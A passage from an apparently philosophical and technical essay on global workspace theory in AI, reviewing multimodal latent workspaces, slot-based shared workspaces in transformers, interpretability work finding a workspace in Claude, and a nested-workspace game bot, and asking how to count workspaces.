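One of the datasets, Simple Shapes, consists of images of a single coloured shape on a black background. One such image might show a small, light green triangle pointing to the upper right. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which the vision module compresses to 12. The encoder E_v turns these into 12 other numbers, which are the workspace's representation of the triangle, and D_t turns those into the 12 numbers that the language module would use for a matching sentence.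 From these, another part of the language module predicts the object's attributes and the sentence's grammar, which are enough to produce a description like "a small light green triangle, pointing to the northeast".

On the way back, E_t turns the language module's numbers into a workspace vector, D_v turns that into a vision vector, and the vision module draws a triangle. The full-cycle loss is the difference between the 12 vision numbers at the start and the 12 at the end, and doesn't compare pixels. Writing the sentence out and feeding it back in as text loses the triangle's exact size, because "small" covers a range of sizes. Devillers and colleagues avoided this problem in some experiments by replacing sentences with a "proto-language", a list of numbers that gives the shape, position, size, colour and angle exactly.

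### What the 2023 experiments found

The Simple Shapes dataset contains 500,000 images with descriptions. A second dataset, Factory, has 200,000 images of a simulated factory floor in which only a table's position, angle and colour vary. For both datasets, Devillers and colleagues varied the number of matched pairs available for training, from 50 to the whole set, and used the remaining examples unpaired.

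The cycle losses reduced the need for matched data. On Simple Shapes with the proto-language, a model trained with cycles and 5,000 matched pairs translated about as well as a model trained without them on 30,000. The reduction was about 4.5-fold with English sentences, and on Factory it was about sevenfold for the proto-language and 4.3-fold for English. On Simple Shapes, adding unmatched data beyond roughly 50,000 examples helped little.

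Devillers and colleagues also tested whether skills carried over from one sense to the other. They trained a small classifier to find the odd one out among three images, then gave it three descriptions, or two descriptions and an image, with no further training. Models with an aligned common space did well, and the others did much worse, though still better than chance. In another test, the models identified a shape by matching its image to the nearest average of 100 encoded sentences. The model trained with all four losses was right 98.6 per cent of the time, against 87.2 per cent for a model trained with the contrastive loss alone, like CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images with text.

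The advantage carried over to COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs with captions written by people. With only a fifth of the training pairs matched, the full model was better than the contrastive one at finding the right caption for a photograph and vice versa. After training on all the pairs, its visual representations also gave higher accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories (55.7 per cent against 50.3). These gains are fairly modest, and Devillers and colleagues acknowledge that they had the computing resources to run each experiment only once.

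The comparison between models matters more than their scores for deciding how many workspaces a system has. All the models in the main experiments had the same encoders and decoders, connected in the same way, and differed only in their training losses. Yet Devillers and colleagues count only some of them as having a workspace. They require that matching inputs from different senses have the same representation, and that this representation be able to inform the other modules. A CLIP-style model meets only the first criterion, since nothing trains its decoders. A model trained only to translate fails the first, because its image-to-text and text-to-image routes can each use their own intermediate code, giving it two unrelated spaces even though the diagram shows one.

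The wiring alone is therefore not enough to count the workspaces in such a machine. Alignment also comes in degrees, so the count can be unclear even in a system with two modules and a dozen numbers between them. When Devillers and colleagues used the translation and demi-cycle losses without the contrastive one, the image and text vectors lined up only partly, although perfect scores on both losses would provably align them completely.

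### Letting several senses in at once

VanRullen and Kanai's workspace was supposed to select among competing inputs, but the 2023 version did not need to. *Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) took a step towards such selection by allowing two senses to write to the workspace together. The system multiplies each sense's vector by a weight, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range. If one sense has a weight of 1 and the other 0, only the first enters the workspace.

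Maytié and colleagues gave equal weights to two conflicting inputs, an attribute list for a small red shape and an image of a shape that differed in colour and size. The picture they decoded from the workspace showed a shape with a colour and size halfway between the two. A person in a binocular rivalry experiment, by contrast, sees two conflicting pictures alternate. In Dehaene's model, ignition makes one content exclude another. This workspace has a limited capacity but no such mechanism.

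In 2025 the experimenters set the weights by hand. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a mechanism that learns them. Call the workspace vector from sense i g_i = E_i(x_i). The mechanism first gives all n senses equal weight and computes a provisional state,

z_init = tanh( (1/n) Σ_i g_i ),

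where tanh is the squashing function. It then derives a query from this state and a key from each sense, using two learned matrices Q and K:

q = Q z_init,  k_i = K g_i.

The dot product of k_i and q gives each sense a score, and a softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_i = exp(k_i · q) / Σ_j exp(k_j · q).

The final state of the workspace is

z = tanh( Σ_i α_i g_i ),

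and any decoder D_j can translate it into the format of module j. To take invented numbers, if three senses have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The first sense dominates, but the others are still present. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so this selection is graded, unlike the all-or-none entry that the neuronal theory predicts.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues designed the experiment to isolate the effect of attention. They trained the workspace on clean data with random weights, then trained classifiers to read attributes off it, and froze both. They then corrupted some of the inputs and trained the attention mechanism, which had to learn which sense to rely on. In Simple Shapes, which now had images, sentences and attribute lists as three separate modalities, they added noise to two. They also used MM-IMDb, a collection of film posters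 and plot summaries with genre labels, and corrupted either the poster or the summary.

The mechanism had 4,544 trainable parameters on Simple Shapes, while two earlier fusion methods, trained end to end on corrupted data, had 92,578 and 113,340. It still did better than both at most noise levels not used in training. It gave corrupted inputs less weight as the corruption increased, strongly on Simple Shapes and more weakly on the films. What it learned on one task, such as naming the colour, also helped with tasks it had never trained on.

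Two of the tests concern new senses. In one, a particular modality was always noisy during training. When the experimenters then allowed any of the three modalities to be the clean one, accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent. In the other, they trained the attention mechanism without one of the modalities, yet it weighted that modality appropriately afterwards. This is possible because the mechanism applies the same matrix K to every sense, using vectors already in the common format. VanRullen and Kanai had listed connecting new modules to an existing workspace as an open problem. The 2026 result solves only part of it, because the workspace itself had been trained on all three modalities and only the attention mechanism had not.

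Attention also helped on clean film data. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed genres against false ones and counts every genre equally. The workspace scored 65.3 with learned weights and 60.4 with random weights. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 63.3, but they warn against using these scores to rank the systems. Their workspace used the genre labels as a third modality during training, which at least some of the other systems did not. It also scored only 53.5 when they replaced the networks supplying its image and text vectors with weaker ones.

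### Acting, planning and adding

A workspace is supposed to help a system act as well as perceive. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In one task, a simulated robot had to find a table and drive to it. With a global workspace, an agent trained on camera images could do the task from a list of coordinates, and vice versa, with no extra training. Agents that used a CLIP-style common space did not transfer in this way.

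The 2025 system, GW-Dreamer, added planning. It has a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Most world models predict images or physical variables, but this one predicts the next state of the workspace, the reward and whether the task is over. The agent needs a real observation only to start. It then practises on a sequence of imagined workspace states, choosing an action at each step. *World Models* (2026), a survey, includes the workspace approach among recent ways to combine several senses in such models.

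Maytié and colleagues tested GW-Dreamer on moving a shape to the centre of an image and turning it to point upwards. It performed well after about 20,000 steps in the environment. Dreamer, the established method it is based on, needed about 200,000, and so did a version of Dreamer that used the same compressed images and attributes without a workspace. The second result suggests that the common space, and not compression alone, reduced the number of steps needed. However, they had already trained the workspace on randomly sampled data, and the step counts do not appear to include that training.

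When the experimenters removed either the images or the attributes after training, GW-Dreamer kept working, while the performance of the systems without a workspace collapsed. But the experimenters had set the weight of the missing sense to zero themselves, which the 2026 mechanism could in principle do automatically. GW-Dreamer's final performance was slightly below Dreamer's, and the experimenters tested it in only one simple environment.

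*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) describes a system that uses a workspace to add small numbers by counting, keeping only the last digit of the sum. An input module supplies one number, a second module adds 1 to whatever is in the workspace, and an output module reads off the answer. A small recurrent network, the router, controls three gates that determine how much each module contributes. To compute 2 + 3, the router has to open the input gate to let in the 2, open the adding module's gate three times, and then open the output gate.

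In the final stage of training, the router was not given this sequence and learned only from errors in the answer. With hand-built modules and simple codes for the digits, it got every test sum right. With learned modules and images of handwritten digits, it got 90.0 per cent right. In all but one condition, the simpler version was also better than a standard recurrent network and a transformer at adding numbers outside its training range. Single-digit addition is easy, but the time the system took grew in proportion to the number it had to add, as expected if it was working in steps. The other two networks did not show this pattern. The router thus links specialised processes into a new chain one at a time, as *The Brain's Router* proposes people do, though on a tiny scale.

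The version with handwritten digits often kept adding 1 after giving its answer, which filled the workspace with vectors that no longer represented any digit. These vectors didn't affect the answer, because the output gate was closed. But they show that content can occupy a workspace without reaching the module that would act on it. A theory that ties consciousness to workspaces therefore has to specify whether content becomes conscious when it enters the workspace or only when it also reaches such a module.

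### Is each sense's latent space a workspace too?

In the systems that these researchers have built, the separate space for each sense is fairly clearly not a global workspace itself. The vision module for Simple Shapes has an encoder that compresses the image into 12 numbers and a decoder that redraws the image from them. Those numbers resemble the stored image in a motion detector, which Baars would count among a processor's local variables. The vision space has no outside modules to broadcast to, and it can contribute to language or action only through the common space.

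In VanRullen and Kanai's full design, a sense's space also does not become a second workspace when attention connects it. The connection clamps the space to the workspace's internal copy of it, so the two hold the same content and change together. It would be more natural to treat the connected module as an extension of the one workspace. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that this two-way connection could explain why sensory experience is so vivid and detailed. It is unclear whether a module counts as a second workspace when it is disconnected but processing something of its own.

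VanRullen and Kanai list object recognition, detection and segmentation (dividing an image into regions) as jobs that separate modules could do. An engineer could instead put all three into one "vision" module with a common latent space. If the three parts competed to write to that space, and each could use what the others had written, the space would do for them what the global workspace does for the senses. VanRullen and Kanai also accept that a module may have its own independent attention system, for instance to pick out one object among several. A single box in the diagram could then contain selection, a limited space and sharing.

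The language module of the 2023 system can be counted as one specialist or several, depending on how finely we divide it. It includes BERT, a transformer with many layers, and other researchers have treated such layers as modules that communicate through a shared workspace of memory slots, like the four slots in the agents of *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025).

Having several parts is not enough, though. Many vision networks compute one set of features and pass it to separate output stages, such as one for naming objects and another for estimating distance. These stages read from the common space but write nothing back, so the space lacks the exchange that Baars took from the blackboard programs, in which each source could build on what the others had posted.

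VanRullen and Kanai ask, among their open questions, whether a workspace needs a minimum number of modules, and at what point combining two or three senses becomes a "global workspace". Their recipe requires only two modules, and Devillers and colleagues used only two. If two are enough, a vision module with two parts that share a space contains a workspace, and a robot with five such sense modules contains five small workspaces in addition to the large one. If the minimum is higher, say ten, the small ones no longer count as workspaces, but neither does any global latent workspace described above, since none joins more than a handful of modules. It is hard to see what could justify a particular number between these extremes, especially if a machine's consciousness is supposed to depend on it.

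If "global" means reaching the whole system, however many modules it has, then a space can gain or lose that status without any change inside it. The vision module's space is local in the robot because hearing and movement cannot use it directly. If an engineer takes the module out and runs it alone, its common space reaches every part of the system and so becomes global. Putting the module back makes the space local again, even at times when the module is disconnected from the workspace and works exactly as it did alone. Someone who thinks that workspace contents are conscious would have to say that putting the module back ended its experiences, although its parts were still exchanging the same information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar objection to requiring a broadcast to every module, which is that adding one module that receives nothing would end a system's consciousness.

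A defender of the single workspace could accept this consequence. Many properties depend on a thing's surroundings, and a town can stop being a capital without any change to its streets. Experience does not seem to depend on surroundings in this way, but nothing in the theory requires it to depend only on what happens locally. VanRullen and Kanai are cautious about whether even the global space would be conscious. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer could depend heavily on the measure of consciousness used.

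Testing whether two broadcasts can run at once is more useful here than counting modules. An engineer could disconnect the vision module, fill the global workspace with a sound, and show the camera a moving red ball. If the parts of the vision module exchanged information about the ball and used each other's results while the rest of the machine processed the sound, the module would have its own workspace. The two workspaces would be nested rather than parallel, since attention could later pass the module's contents to the global workspace. Anyone who accepts Zeki's view that the brain's colour areas have small experiences of their own would then have a reason to look for experience in the vision module too. If the module only compressed the image, the robot would have one workspace, as its designers intended.

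## Workspaces shared by the modules of a neural network

A global latent workspace joins a few large networks that engineers have trained separately. A workspace can also be part of a single network and join dozens of small modules that learn together. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one such design. Its contents change at every layer or time step, so it is unclear whether a network with twelve layers has one workspace or twelve. It is also unclear whether the workspace-like representations that researchers found in ordinary language models in 2026 form one workspace or a separate one for each layer and position in a text.

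### Writing to a few slots and reading them back

Goyal and colleagues started from networks whose modules exchange information in pairs. In a transformer, each position in the input, such as a word or an image patch, acts as a module. In a network of recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), each module is a small network that keeps its own state from one time step to the next.

Goyal and colleagues use the example of driving a car to show why a shared store is useful. One module follows the lane markings, another steers, and others give alerts. A thud under the wheels may be unlike anything the system encountered in training, but the module that detects it can post a danger signal to the shared store, where all the other modules will read it. The signal can then override routine steering or the tuning of the radio.

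The workspace is a matrix M with one row for each memory slot. The modules' current states form another matrix, R, with one row for each module. A *stage* is one layer of a transformer or one time step of a recurrent network. At each stage the modules first compute their states, and then they compete to write. Every slot produces a query from what it already contains, and every module produces a key and a value from its state. The new content of the slots is

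M_new = softmax( (M W_q)(R W_k)ᵀ / √d ) R W_v,

where W_q, W_k and W_v are learned matrices and d is the length of a key. The softmax gives each slot one weight per module. The slot's new content is the average of the modules' values with these weights, and a gate then blends it with the old content. Since each query comes from what a slot already holds, the workspace influences what enters it next, as Baars thought it should.

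Finally, every module reads the slots. Module i produces a query q_i from its state h_i, and slot j produces a key κ_j and a value v_j. Then

s_ij = exp(q_i · κ_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · κ_l / √d),

h_i ← h_i + Σ_j s_ij v_j.

Every module reads the slots, including those that lost the competition. But each module has its own weights, so the steering module may read mostly from slot 1 and the radio module mostly from slot 3. This is a looser form of broadcast than Baars's television station, which sends the same programme to everyone.

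The softmax in the write equation gives every module some influence on every slot. This is called *soft* competition. In *top-k* competition, only the k highest-scoring modules write anything. Suppose four modules compete for one slot, with these invented scores: 2 for the thud detector, 1 for the lane module, 0 for a module tracking the car in front, and −1 for the radio module. Under soft competition, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Under top-k competition with k = 2, the first two get about 0.73 and 0.27, and the others get exactly zero.

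Top-k competition can therefore exclude a content from the workspace completely. But exactly k modules write at every stage, however weak their signals, so this is not ignition, which requires a signal to cross a threshold.

The slots can also save computation. With pairwise attention, each of 100 modules compares itself with all 100, which makes 10,000 comparisons per stage. With 8 slots, writing takes 8 × 100 comparisons and reading takes another 100 × 8, or 1,600 in total. For 1,000 modules, the figures are a million and 16,000. With 16 modules, the two methods need the same number of comparisons, and with fewer than 16, the 8-slot workspace needs more than pairwise attention.

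### Does the bottleneck help?

Goyal and colleagues replaced pairwise attention with the workspace in several existing networks. In one task, a transformer had to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. In another, it answered questions about six coloured shapes and their relations to one another. The versions with a workspace learned faster than the ordinary transformer on both tasks and reached higher accuracy. The researchers also trained RIMs with ten modules on one Atari game and then on a second. Over 36 pairs of games, the median ratio of performance with a workspace to performance without one was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second.

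The results on CATER, a set of videos, were closer. The network had to locate a target object in the last frame, although other objects might have covered and moved it. An ordinary transformer was right 70.8 per cent of the time, a version with soft competition 71.3 per cent, and one with top-k competition 71.1 per cent. These gains are about as large as the variation Goyal and colleagues report for each score, so they are weak evidence that the workspace helped on this task.

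Most of these comparisons also cannot show whether the improvement came from the workspace's small size. A test with bouncing balls can, because Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots. They had a network called SCOFF predict where the balls would go next, and measured its prediction error and how well it kept the balls apart in its internal representation.

| Communication between modules | Separation of the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error (lower is better) |
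|---|---|---|
| In pairs, no workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The network performed worse with two slots than with no workspace, and only slightly better with ten. On this task, a limited capacity therefore improved performance as well as saving computation. This is only one task, though, and the best number of slots may depend on how many objects the network has to track. The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of competition, since the soft and top-k versions scored almost the same on CATER.

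### One workspace or twelve

The Set Transformer, another network that passes information through a bottleneck, scored only 65.3 per cent on CATER. Its bottleneck starts afresh at every layer, from vectors that do not change after training. The slots in Goyal and colleagues' network keep their contents from one layer to the next or, in a recurrent network, through a whole episode. Goyal and colleagues argue that a store with a memory can adjust which information enters it during processing. The two networks also differ in other ways, so persistence may not explain the whole gap in their scores. Persistence is also the main thing that affects how many workspaces a network seems to have.

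Suppose a transformer has 12 layers, 100 positions and 8 slots that persist from layer to layer. At layer 1, the positions write to the slots and read them back. At layer 2, the slots still hold the earlier contents, which the positions revise, and this continues through layer 12. It is natural to call the slots one workspace whose contents change over time, with each layer as a new moment, just as the woman's workspace held first a sentence and then a car horn.

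Now suppose that the slots reset at each layer. The positions fill 8 blank slots, read them, and start again with 8 blank slots at the next layer, so layer 5's slots receive nothing directly from layer 4's. This looks like twelve workspaces with 96 slots in total, each workspace broadcasting once.

New slots may still inherit a great deal indirectly. The read equation adds the slots' contents to each module's state, so a danger signal from layer 4 is still in the modules at layer 5, and they can write it to the new slots. The signal could stay available through all twelve layers even if no slot kept it from one layer to the next. Persistent slots, however, may keep nothing. If the gate let new content replace the old entirely, and the queries ignored what the slots had held before, the "one workspace" network would compute exactly what the "twelve workspaces" network computes.

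Most networks would fall somewhere between these extremes. If the gate keeps a share g of each slot's old content at every update, a share g¹¹ of layer 1's content remains after the eleven updates that follow layer 1. That is about 31 per cent if g is 0.9, but only 0.05 per cent if g is 0.5. No value of g stands out as the point where one workspace becomes twelve.

A slot has no fixed place in memory. The software can put layer 5's slots at the same address as layer 4's or at a different one without changing anything the network computes. A slot is therefore unlike a blackboard, which stays on the wall and so still seems to be the same blackboard after it is wiped.

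The learned matrices are a better guide to the number of workspaces. If all twelve layers share the same matrices, as in the main transformer that Goyal and colleagues used for comparison, running the network amounts to running one layer twelve times, which favours counting one workspace. If each layer has its own matrices, each selects what to write in its own way, and a count of twelve is easier to defend.

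Networks that produce text one word at a time multiply the possibilities. While such a network learns to predict the next word, no position may use information from later ones. For these tasks, Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position. The version at position 50 draws on positions 1 to 50, and the version at position 51 draws on one more. The same small network then has four possible counts:

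| | One version for all positions | One version per position |
|---|---|---|
| Slots persist across layers | 1 | 100 |
| Slots reset at each layer | 12 | 1,200 |

For the brain and for machines built in clusters, a useful test was whether two broadcasts could run at once without displacing each other. The test gives a fairly clear answer for the layers of a neural network. Layer 5 cannot start on an input until layer 4 has finished with it, so only one broadcast can run at a time, which again favours a single workspace.

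Using simultaneous broadcasts to tell workspaces apart works badly for positions. When a computer reads a finished text, it can process all 100 positions side by side or one after another and get the same results, so the number of workspaces would depend on how the software schedules its work. A better version of the test for such networks is whether a content at one position prevents another content from being used elsewhere, whatever the order of the computations.

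### A workspace that nobody designed

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in trained language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are transformers without special slots. At each text position, the model has a long vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a small part of this vector works like a workspace. Because people can usually put into words what they are conscious of, they searched for representations that a model is ready to put into words.

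Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, works out what a vector inside the model tends to make the model say. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The lens calculates how a tiny change in this vector would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones, and averages the result over positions and 1,000 sample texts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ ≥ t.

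Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that converts the model's final vectors into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is needed because a vector may lead to a word in one context by accident. The lens picks out words that the vector would make more likely across many contexts, even if the model is not about to output them.

Each word or word fragment in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at every layer. The *J-space* is the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal vectors.

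Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions to reason. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the experimenters swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a hidden step like this, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

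A workspace should also make the same content available for many purposes. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected if different processes read the same representation. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 exchanges succeeded, including 42 of the 48 with countries but none with number words. Some more succeeded when the experimenters doubled the strength of the exchange. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in a way that the lens misses.

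Other processing went on without the J-space. When the experimenters replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentence classification. Workspace theory draws a similar distinction between flexible, conscious thought and practised routines.

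The model also showed signs of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues fed it a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's vector changed smoothly with the proportions. In layers beyond a little over a third of the way through the model, the vector switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache regard the discovery as a landmark, but they write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They are not fully independent judges, because they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and some of the analyses answered their questions. The models are also Anthropic's own, although Gurnee and colleagues have published code for applying the lens to other models.

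We could tell the delivery robot's two workspaces apart by which modules used each one. We may not be able to count a language model's workspaces this way. The experiments did not find clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and a language model may not contain any well-defined groups of modules.

### Per model, per pass or per position

Gurnee and colleagues refer to "a global workspace" in their title, but their experiments leave open what each workspace belongs to. Counting one workspace per model would confuse a shared format with a shared workspace. Training fixes a single set of J-space directions, which the model uses in every conversation. But thousands of copies of a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and representing a spider in one has no effect on the others.

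The broadcast that Gurnee and colleagues describe takes place within a single forward pass, which suggests one workspace per pass. But the number of passes depends on the software. A program can feed a text of 100 positions through the model in one pass, in two passes of 50, or in 100 passes of one position each, and the vectors inside the model come out the same apart from rounding. Counting one workspace per pass would therefore give 1, 2 or 100 workspaces for the same text, so the count is weak evidence about the model.

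The remaining candidates for having a workspace are single token positions and whole conversations (a token is a word or word fragment). Gurnee and colleagues write of a "per-token-position workspace" when they compare the model's memory with a person's. The capacity limit supports this, since only about 25 directions are typically active at a position. A single workspace for the whole conversation would not be very limited, because 100 positions could have 2,500 active directions between them, and attention can also retrieve what earlier positions computed, which does not fade as a person's working memory does.

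However, the positions are closely connected. In the middle layers, the same word often stays at the top of the lens's list from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues also identified a small group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, that pass on J-space contents especially well. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the user's message, and the model reported it 54 per cent of the time. When they switched off these heads, the rate dropped to 9 per cent. Because contents persist and move between positions in this way, the positions look more like one workspace changing over time than hundreds of separate ones.

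An experiment with two simultaneous tasks comes close to testing this. The model copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. In one example, fruit words appeared in the J-space at a fragment of the word "crookedly", and the answer, seven, appeared at the word "on". Where one task's content was present, the other's content was present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. Two plain concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, were not separated in this way and often appeared at the same position.

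The fruit and the arithmetic thus competed at each position, but both could become prominent somewhere in the sentence. The answer to the arithmetic did so in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95. We would expect this result from many small workspaces that share information, but also from one workspace that switches quickly between two jobs, since the positions follow one another in time as the model writes. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could plant demanding content at one position, switch off the heads that connect it to other positions, and measure whether it still disrupts unrelated work there.

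The same problem arises with layers. When the model read a list of unrelated words, experimenters found about six of them in the J-space at any point if they searched all the middle layers, but only one or two if they searched a single layer, because different layers held different words. The layers also have somewhat different functions. For a sentence that hinted at France, removing the France direction from the earlier middle layers made the model worse at avoiding the name when told to, but left it able to give the name when asked. Removing it from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

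Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth in a transformer could play the role that time plays in the brain. On that view, six words spread over many layers are like a few thoughts in quick succession, and they belong to one workspace. In support of this, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so contents carry over as they do in persistent slots, and the J-space directions keep a similar arrangement throughout the middle band. Dehaene and Naccache also propose that 25 active directions may amount to a single "state of mind", because many of the words describe one object or scene. A single workspace is therefore the better description across layers, but the evidence does not clearly favour one workspace or several across positions.

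Engineers can add another level by having several language models work together. Suppose eight copies of a model form two teams of four, and each team posts messages to its own board. If each board has room for only a few messages, and the team's members compete to post them, both boards meet the usual conditions for a workspace, and the system has two at this level. A board that keeps every message is closer to an archive. In either case, each of the eight copies has its own J-space contents, which influence what it posts.

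The units that philosophers count do not neatly match any of these levels. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, David Chalmers distinguishes several things a user of a language model might be talking to, including the model itself, the hardware running it, the "thread" of one conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can continue across conversations. He favours the virtual instance when a single model gives the replies, and the thread when several models do. A thread contains many text positions, so if each position has its own workspace, one conversational partner has hundreds or thousands of workspaces.

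### What the engineers say about consciousness

Goyal and colleagues based their design for coordinating modules on workspace theory and judged the design by its performance. They do not claim that their networks are conscious. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) apply workspace theory to artificial intelligence more broadly, but confine their argument to access consciousness. They see no grounds for assuming that artificial agents have phenomenal consciousness.

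Gurnee and colleagues likewise present their results as evidence about access and take no position on subjective experience. One of their experiments shows why a model's reports about itself would not settle whether it has experiences. When they suppressed part of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness in more mechanical language, with fewer references to feeling. But its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as waiting by the phone for bad news, changed in the same way. The J-space seems to support talk about experience in general, whether or not the model has experiences itself.

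The researchers also found the workspace in the model before it was trained as an assistant. At that stage, the J-space mostly followed the text. After the training, it also contained reactions suited to the assistant's role. For instance, when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, words such as "dangerous" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the message. A workspace can therefore exist before it has a settled point of view, so it is risky to count workspaces by counting the characters a model can play.

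Dehaene and Naccache link workspaces to consciousness more strongly. They hold that for a person or an animal, being conscious of something is simply having it enter the workspace, and that a machine could in principle be conscious in the same way. They still urge caution about Claude, which lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past, and whose sense of self differs from a human's.

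## Workspaces nested inside larger ones

The workspaces of the two teams of language models would be nested if each team sent its winning message to a third board that everyone could read. Engineers have built a simple system with one workspace feeding another, and it won a computer game contest in 2010. In some theories, the brain has many more levels, from single neurons up to a workspace that spans the cortex. These theories differ on how much of the hierarchy is conscious.

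### A game character with two workspaces

CERA-CRANIUM is a control system for robots and game characters, based on Baars's theory. *The awakening of conscious bots*, by Arrabales and Muñoz, describes CC-Bot2, a version that played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. It has four layers. The lowest connects the bot to the game. Above it, the physical layer contains a workspace for processors that deal with simple events, such as a player coming into view. The mission layer contains a second workspace, whose processors work out what those events mean for the bot's goals. An attention mechanism in the core layer, at the top, regulates both workspaces.

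Many processors run at once in each workspace and compete for activation. The system estimates how much each one can contribute to the current problem and activates it accordingly.

Suppose another player shoots the bot from the left. The bot's health falls, and a processor in the physical layer called AttackDetector posts a "being damaged" percept, a small packet of data about the event. EnemyDetector then looks for a possible attacker and, if it finds one, posts an "enemy attacking" percept. Arrabales and Muñoz list EnemyDetector in the physical layer, but their sample code registers it in the mission layer, so it is unclear where the information crosses from one workspace to the other.

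In the mission workspace, a processor called SelectEnemyToShoot picks a target and generates a "fire" action. One processor responds to this action by aiming and shooting. Another generates movements to dodge the enemy's fire, and these take priority over the bot's usual random wandering. On the way back down, the system breaks complex behaviours into simpler ones until it reaches single commands the game can carry out. At the end of each cycle, the bot performs only the most active action.

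The core layer sets an *active context*, such as a direction in space, based on the percepts that reach it, and sends it down to both workspaces. If an enemy is on the left, the context is set to the left, so percepts from that side are more likely to get further processing, and "shoot to the left" is chosen over "shoot to the right". The losing action either disappears or waits in a queue until it is too old to be useful. Through the context, what the bot has just perceived influences what it perceives next.

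The physical workspace does some processing of its own as well as supplying the higher one. *Integrated Attention for Cognitive Robotics*, by Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis, describes an earlier version for robots in which processors combined simple percepts into complex ones. They sent these up to the higher workspace and also posted them back to the lower one, where other physical processors could build on them. The two workspaces can also be active at the same time. Arrabales and Muñoz distinguish a reflex that runs through the physical layer, a mission behaviour that the bot performs "unconsciously", and a task that it performs "consciously" through the core layer, and they say that all three can go on at once. In the earlier robot, some physical processors received every simple percept they had subscribed to, whatever the core layer was attending to, so that the robot could always react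 to an imminent collision.

By these standards the system has two nested workspaces. However, Arrabales and colleagues acknowledge that one workspace could have done the same processing. They used two to keep the processors specific to the robot's body separate from those specific to its mission. If one workspace would have been enough, an engineer could merge the two without changing what the robot does, and anyone who counts subjects by counting workspaces would have to accept that the merger might remove a subject. The designers use "conscious" for the role that a process plays in control, and do not argue that the robot has experiences.

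CC-Bot2 won the 2010 BotPrize, a version of the Turing test in which bots try to pass for human players. Its humanness rating of 31.8 per cent was the highest of any bot, though not high enough to pass. The rating applied to the whole bot, including its aiming, dodging and attention, and Arrabales and Muñoz report no comparison with a version that had the same processors in a single workspace. The rating therefore doesn't show whether nesting helped. They describe the bot as only a partial implementation of their model.

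The robot experiments do not isolate the effect of nesting either. A robot exploring an office mapped 0.19 square metres per second with one attention context, 0.29 with two and 0.36 with three. The robot with one context did not use the upper layers, so the first improvement came with a second workspace, but also with a new goal, a new processor and a working attention mechanism. The second improvement came from adding a third context when both workspaces were already in use.

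### Zeki's three levels

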